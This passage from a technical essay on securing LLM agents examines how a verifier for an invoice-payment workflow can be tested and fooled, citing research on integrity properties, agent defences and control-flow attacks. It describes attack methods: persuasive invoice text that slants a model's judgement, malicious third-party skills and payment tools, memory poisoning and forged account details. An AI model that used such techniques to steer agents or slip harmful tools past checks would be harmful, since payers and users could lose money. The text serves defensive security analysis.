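Some alterations should not cause a rejection. If the tester removes the failed attempt in record 2 and re-signs the rest, the remaining records show a normal run in which the first attempt succeeded. Only outside evidence, such as the database's log, could reveal the missing attempt. Likewise, if the invoice and the purchase order give the same account number, taking the number from the invoice leaves the payment unchanged and the equality check passes. The test invoice therefore needs a different account number. Somebody also has to work out the correct verdict for each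 alteration before the test.

A full set of correct rejections is weaker evidence that a verifier works than a single wrong acceptance is that it doesn't. *Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues) makes this point about a similar test for defences that keep a program to its graph, in which the tester protects a very small vulnerable program and tries to attack it. A defence that fails is insecure, but one that passes may still fail on a larger program.

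The verifier also needs runs that look unusual but are legitimate:

- each of the seven permitted paths, including the one that ends after three failed reads
- an amount written as "1,840.00" in one document and 1840 in the other
- a supplier's name with accented letters
- a payment made one minute before the approval expires
- a purchase order that the purchasing department corrected after the approval but before step B
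- a run with a revision that finance signed

Rejecting any of these is a false rejection. False rejections delay payments, and if they are frequent, the staff who handle them will probably start approving held payments without checking them.

### How many trials a clean result needs

Suppose the verifier misses a share p of faulty runs. The chance that it catches all of n independent faulty runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

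(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. The limits given earlier for small test sets, such as 1.7% for the 174 cases of *Authenticated Workflows*, come from the same formula.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single miss in 400 trials raises the bound to about 1.2%. The formula also applies to false rejections. If the verifier accepts all 400 legitimate runs in a test, the true false-rejection rate could still be 0.75%. For a company with 10,000 invoices a year, that would mean 75 payments wrongly held.

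The trials have to be independent, and with fixed rules they often aren't. Submitting one altered trace 400 times counts as one trial, because the program gives the same answer each time. Dropping step C from 400 different invoices adds little, because the same few lines of code reject them all. For fixed rules, the tester learns more from testing every transition, limit and binding once than from running a large number of trials. The bound is more informative when results vary from case to case, as they do when a model judges the text of an email or when real invoices arrive in unexpected formats.

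### Attackers don't sample at random

The bound applies only to runs like those the tester sampled. Suppose the verifier misreads amounts that contain a rare character, and one faulty run in 1,000 contains it. A test of 400 faulty runs has a 67% chance of missing this flaw, and the resulting bound of 0.75% is correct for runs like those. But an attacker who discovers the character will put it in every invoice, and the verifier will then miss every attack.

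An attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can still succeed by making many of them. If each invoice has a 0.75% chance of getting through, submitting 100 gives the attacker a 53% chance of at least one success.

Attackers also move to whatever a defence leaves open. *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2005) predicted this for ordinary programs. Most attacks at the time redirected a program's control flow. The paper attributed this to convenience, because such attacks require little knowledge of the program, and predicted that once defences protected control flow, attackers would have a reason to corrupt other data instead. *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (Chong, 2025) reports that attacks on non-control data have become a popular research topic because of the growing number of control-flow defences. This is evidence of a shift among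 researchers, and criminals may have been slower to change.

A better test therefore gives skilled people the verifier's code and rules, lets them attack it repeatedly, and reports how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. The bank can also limit an attacker's attempts, for example by sending a supplier's invoices to a person after two rejections.

### Four harmful runs that fit the graph

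The verifier should accept all four of the following runs, because none of them breaks a rule that it checks.

The verifier can accept a harmful run when the approved graph is itself wrong. Suppose the purchase order is for 1,840 Swedish kronor, and the supplier sends an invoice for 1,840 euros, which is more than ten times as much. Step C compares the "total" field in both documents and finds a match, and the payment tool pays in euros. Finance signed a graph with no rule about currency, so every step, value and signature passes the verifier's checks. Testing with altered runs would reveal this only if the tester thought of currencies, in which case the approver could have added the rule.

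The verifier will accept a run that uses a false value from a trusted source. Suppose that before the run, a fraudster phones the purchasing department, poses as the supplier and gives a new account number, which a clerk enters in the purchase order. Step B returns what the database contains, and D pays that account. The verifier accepts the run because the binding holds and the label shows high integrity. Catching the fraud requires information from outside the company's records, such as the account holder's name at the receiving bank.

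A malicious payment tool could transfer 1,840 euros to the right account and return a genuine receipt, but also set up a standing order that sends its developer 90 euros a month. The verifier would accept the run because the trace and the bank's list of payments for that day would each contain only the one transfer. A credential that permits single transfers but not standing orders would prevent this.

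**A slanted judgement.** Suppose an order is for 1,800 euros and the invoice adds 40 for delivery. In step C of the approved graph, a model decides whether such a difference is reasonable. The supplier has written on the invoice that leading companies in the industry regard its delivery charge as exceptionally fair. The invoice contains no instructions for the model and no false account number. Without the supplier's claim, the model would have sent the invoice to the user. With it, the model approves the charge, and the agent continues to step D along a permitted transition.

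A second model's review may not help with the last case. Foerster and colleagues tried two safeguards against branch steering on web pages. One compared the first model's reading of the screen with the page's code, and the other had a separate model review it. Fake cookie notices got past the first safeguard when the banner's code imitated a notice. Altered pixels in a banner got past the second, even at a strict setting that raised many false alarms. For the delivery charge, the approver can replace the judgement with a rule, such as a maximum of 2% of the order. That rule would refer the 40-euro charge to the user whatever is written on the invoice.

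### The four integrity properties

Seeing what a graph check leaves out requires a wider standard. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, a position paper by Qu, Xu and colleagues (May 2026), proposes one that covers the whole route from the user's request to its effects. It compares an agent with a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. A secure agent should preserve the user's intent, just as a correct compiler preserves the meaning of source code. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because a request such as "pay the supplier" lacks the exact meaning that source code has.

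They derive four properties from two sources of trouble, untrusted data and untrusted tools:

| Property | Requirement | Breach in the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction Integrity | every action goes back to an authenticated user's instruction | the agent skips the comparison because the invoice tells it to |
| Data Flow Integrity | values in a call obey the rules on where they may come from and go | the agent pays the account in the forged notice |
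| Judgment Integrity | irrelevant additions to the data don't change a decision | praise for the delivery charge changes the model's verdict |
| Tool Integrity | a tool does only what its interface and documentation declare | the payment tool sets up a standing order |

The third has a formula. If q is the request, d the data the agent must read and J(q, d) its decision, then

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

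for every addition δ that wouldn't change the answer of a correct reasoner. A tester can apply this directly by giving the model the same invoice with and without the supplier's praise and counting how often the decision changes. The approved graph's order check covers much of the first property and its bindings much of the second. Neither covers the other two.

The argument that no attack can succeed if all four integrity properties hold is a case analysis. At each time step, an agent reasons about data, constructs an action by choosing a tool and filling in its arguments, or executes the action. An attacker can succeed only by corrupting one of these operations. Judgment Integrity protects reasoning, Instruction Integrity protects the choice of tool, Data Flow Integrity protects the arguments, and Tool Integrity protects execution.

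Qu and colleagues then rate eleven defences by analysing their designs. "Full" means that the defence provably enforces the property:

| Defence | Instruction | Data flow | Judgement | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, PIA-Detection | partial | partial | partial | none |
| TaskShield, DRIFT | partial | partial | none | none |
| Progent | partial | guaranteed where a policy specifies it | none | none |
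| CaMeL | full | full | none | none |
| NemoClaw | none | none | none | partial |
| SafeClaw-R | partial | none | none | partial |
| IronClaw, SeClaw, SecureClaw | partial | partial | partial | partial |

The first six defences assume that tools do what their descriptions say. The other five protect OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework whose users install "skills" written by third parties. Qu and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills. They also cite a campaign that planted malicious skills to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, though they put the number of planted skills at over 1,000 in one passage and at "hundreds" in another. Sandboxes limit what such a skill can reach, but they must still let a payment tool reach the bank. Qu and colleagues suggest running tools under observation to see whether their behaviour matches the description,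 although a malicious tool could behave as described whenever it detects a test.

Some of the ratings are generous. PromptArmor and PIA-Detection get partial ratings for judgement because they remove injected instructions, but the supplier's praise contains no instruction to remove. CaMeL's full rating for data flow depends on somebody writing the right policy for every tool, which Qu and colleagues themselves call impractical when there are many third-party skills. No defence gets more than a partial rating for judgement or tools, which seems right.

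### Whether the four properties suffice

Each property in effect guarantees that nobody has corrupted a particular kind of operation, so the argument holds only if the list of operations is complete and the definitions cover all the harm.

The list has a gap between constructing an action and executing it. Yang and colleagues found that a shell command passes through five stages before reaching a program, and any of them can change it. They examined 47,828 shell calls from the working sessions of six developers at one company. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that carried program code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. All ten agent programs they measured changed some calls, and no attacker was involved.

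A fifth requirement, that the tool receives the call the agent constructed, would cover these stages more clearly than counting them as part of execution and applying Tool Integrity to them. Tool Integrity compares each component with its own documentation, and two components can both follow their documentation but interpret a quotation mark differently.

This gap affects the invoice verifier too. If a payment tool passed a long list of transfers to another program as command text, a stage that cuts off long text could drop the last few transfers, while the trace would contain the full list. The recorder therefore has to log what the tool received, not only what the model sent. Yang and colleagues' remedy, INTACT, delivers a call through a channel that the faulty stage doesn't interpret, such as a file, or else refuses the call. In their benchmark, it recovered 79.2% of the failures that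 involved a changed call.

A list of single time steps also represents memory poorly. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes attacks in which text stored during one task changes which tools the agent chooses, and in what order, in later harmless tasks. The effect could return after a correction. Separating memories by role reduced the attacks but didn't eliminate them. Qu and colleagues require labels on sensitive data to persist between sessions, which helps. But the properties then have to hold for everything the agent has ever stored, and a verifier that checks only the current trace can't confirm that.

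The definitions leave out some harm even if the list is complete. A run that pays the fraudulent account in the purchase order satisfies all four properties, because the user authorised the payment, the value came from the permitted source, the tools worked as described, and a correct reasoner with the same data would have paid. Instruction Integrity also accepts any action within the scope of a document that the user told the agent to follow, so it would accept a run in which an attacker had rewritten that document. All 19 attacks that got past SIEVE on AgentLure worked this way.

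The formula for judgement is too weak, because a model that approves every delivery charge satisfies it: nothing changes that model's decision. It is also too strict, because a sensible model that chooses its words partly at random can reach different decisions on the same invoice, which violates the formula without any attack. A usable version would compare how often the model approves with and without the addition, and would separately test whether its decisions are good.

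Qu and colleagues describe the four properties as an ideal that current systems can't fully meet. The properties give builders a very useful list of questions, especially the two about judgement and tools, which a graph check doesn't cover. But the argument doesn't prove that nothing else can go wrong.

### What attacks on ordinary programs showed

Program security researchers had already shown that a run can follow its graph and still do harm. Chen and colleagues attacked widely used file-transfer, web and remote-login servers without changing the control data. They corrupted four other kinds of data: configuration, user input, user identity, and the values that decide a branch. Each attack did as much damage as a conventional attack on the same flaw. In the invoice task, the corresponding data would be the payment limit, the invoice number, the approver's identity and the result of the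 comparison.

In *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity*, Castro, Costa and Harris responded with a check much like a binding. Before the run, their tool lists the instructions that may write each value the program reads. During the run, it records which instruction last wrote each value and stops the program if that instruction isn't on the list. The method raises no false alarms, because the list includes every legitimate writer, but it can miss attacks when the list is too broad. For example, it treats all fields of a record as a single object, much as a binding to "the invoice" treats the total and the account alike. The tool made processor-intensive programs 44% to 103% slower on average.

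In 2015, Carlini and colleagues asked how much protection even a perfect graph could give. They assumed a graph that permits a jump only if some harmless run makes the same jump, which is stricter than any real tool can manage. Powerful attacks were still possible in five of six programs. They called the technique control-flow bending, because the attacker chooses among permitted jumps. It works because the check tests each jump separately, without keeping a record of earlier ones. In the invoice graph, a check of single transitions would allow a hundred attempts at B, since each retry after a failure is a permitted transition.

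The usual response is to have the defence keep a record of earlier steps. A shadow stack, a protected list of where each subroutine must return, stopped the attacker from running arbitrary code in three of the six programs. Carlini and colleagues also criticised measuring a defence by the share of jump targets it removes, because removing 99% of the targets in a 10-megabyte program still leaves 100,000, far more than an attacker usually needs.

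Hu, Shinde and colleagues (2016), in *Data-Oriented Programming*, showed that an attacker who corrupts only a program's data can in principle make it carry out any computation, by chaining operations the program already contains. Eight of the nine programs they examined had the necessary operations, and they confirmed that arbitrary computation was possible in two.

Control-flow attestation addresses part of this, because a verifier that knows the exact path can detect when a user takes a valid path without authorization. But Abera and colleagues and Dessouky and colleagues both exclude attacks that change data without changing the path, which the latter called an open problem in 2017. According to Chong's survey, the wider threat from non-control data is still inadequately addressed. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (Caulfield and Rattanavipanon, 2024) presents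 SABRE, a tool that makes better use of the existing evidence. It uses the recorded path to find the instruction that corrupted the control data, then generates a repair for two common kinds of memory error. An agent's verifier could similarly use a rejected trace to find which document introduced the wrong account.

Agents are easier to attack than these programs in one respect, because an attacker only has to write text that the agent will read and doesn't need a memory error. They can also be easier to restrict. The six steps of the invoice graph offer few operations to chain, and none of them can run arbitrary commands. But if the approver adds a shell tool to the graph, even as a single step limited to one call, that call can run a whole program and still pass a check on the order of steps, because it counts as one permitted call.
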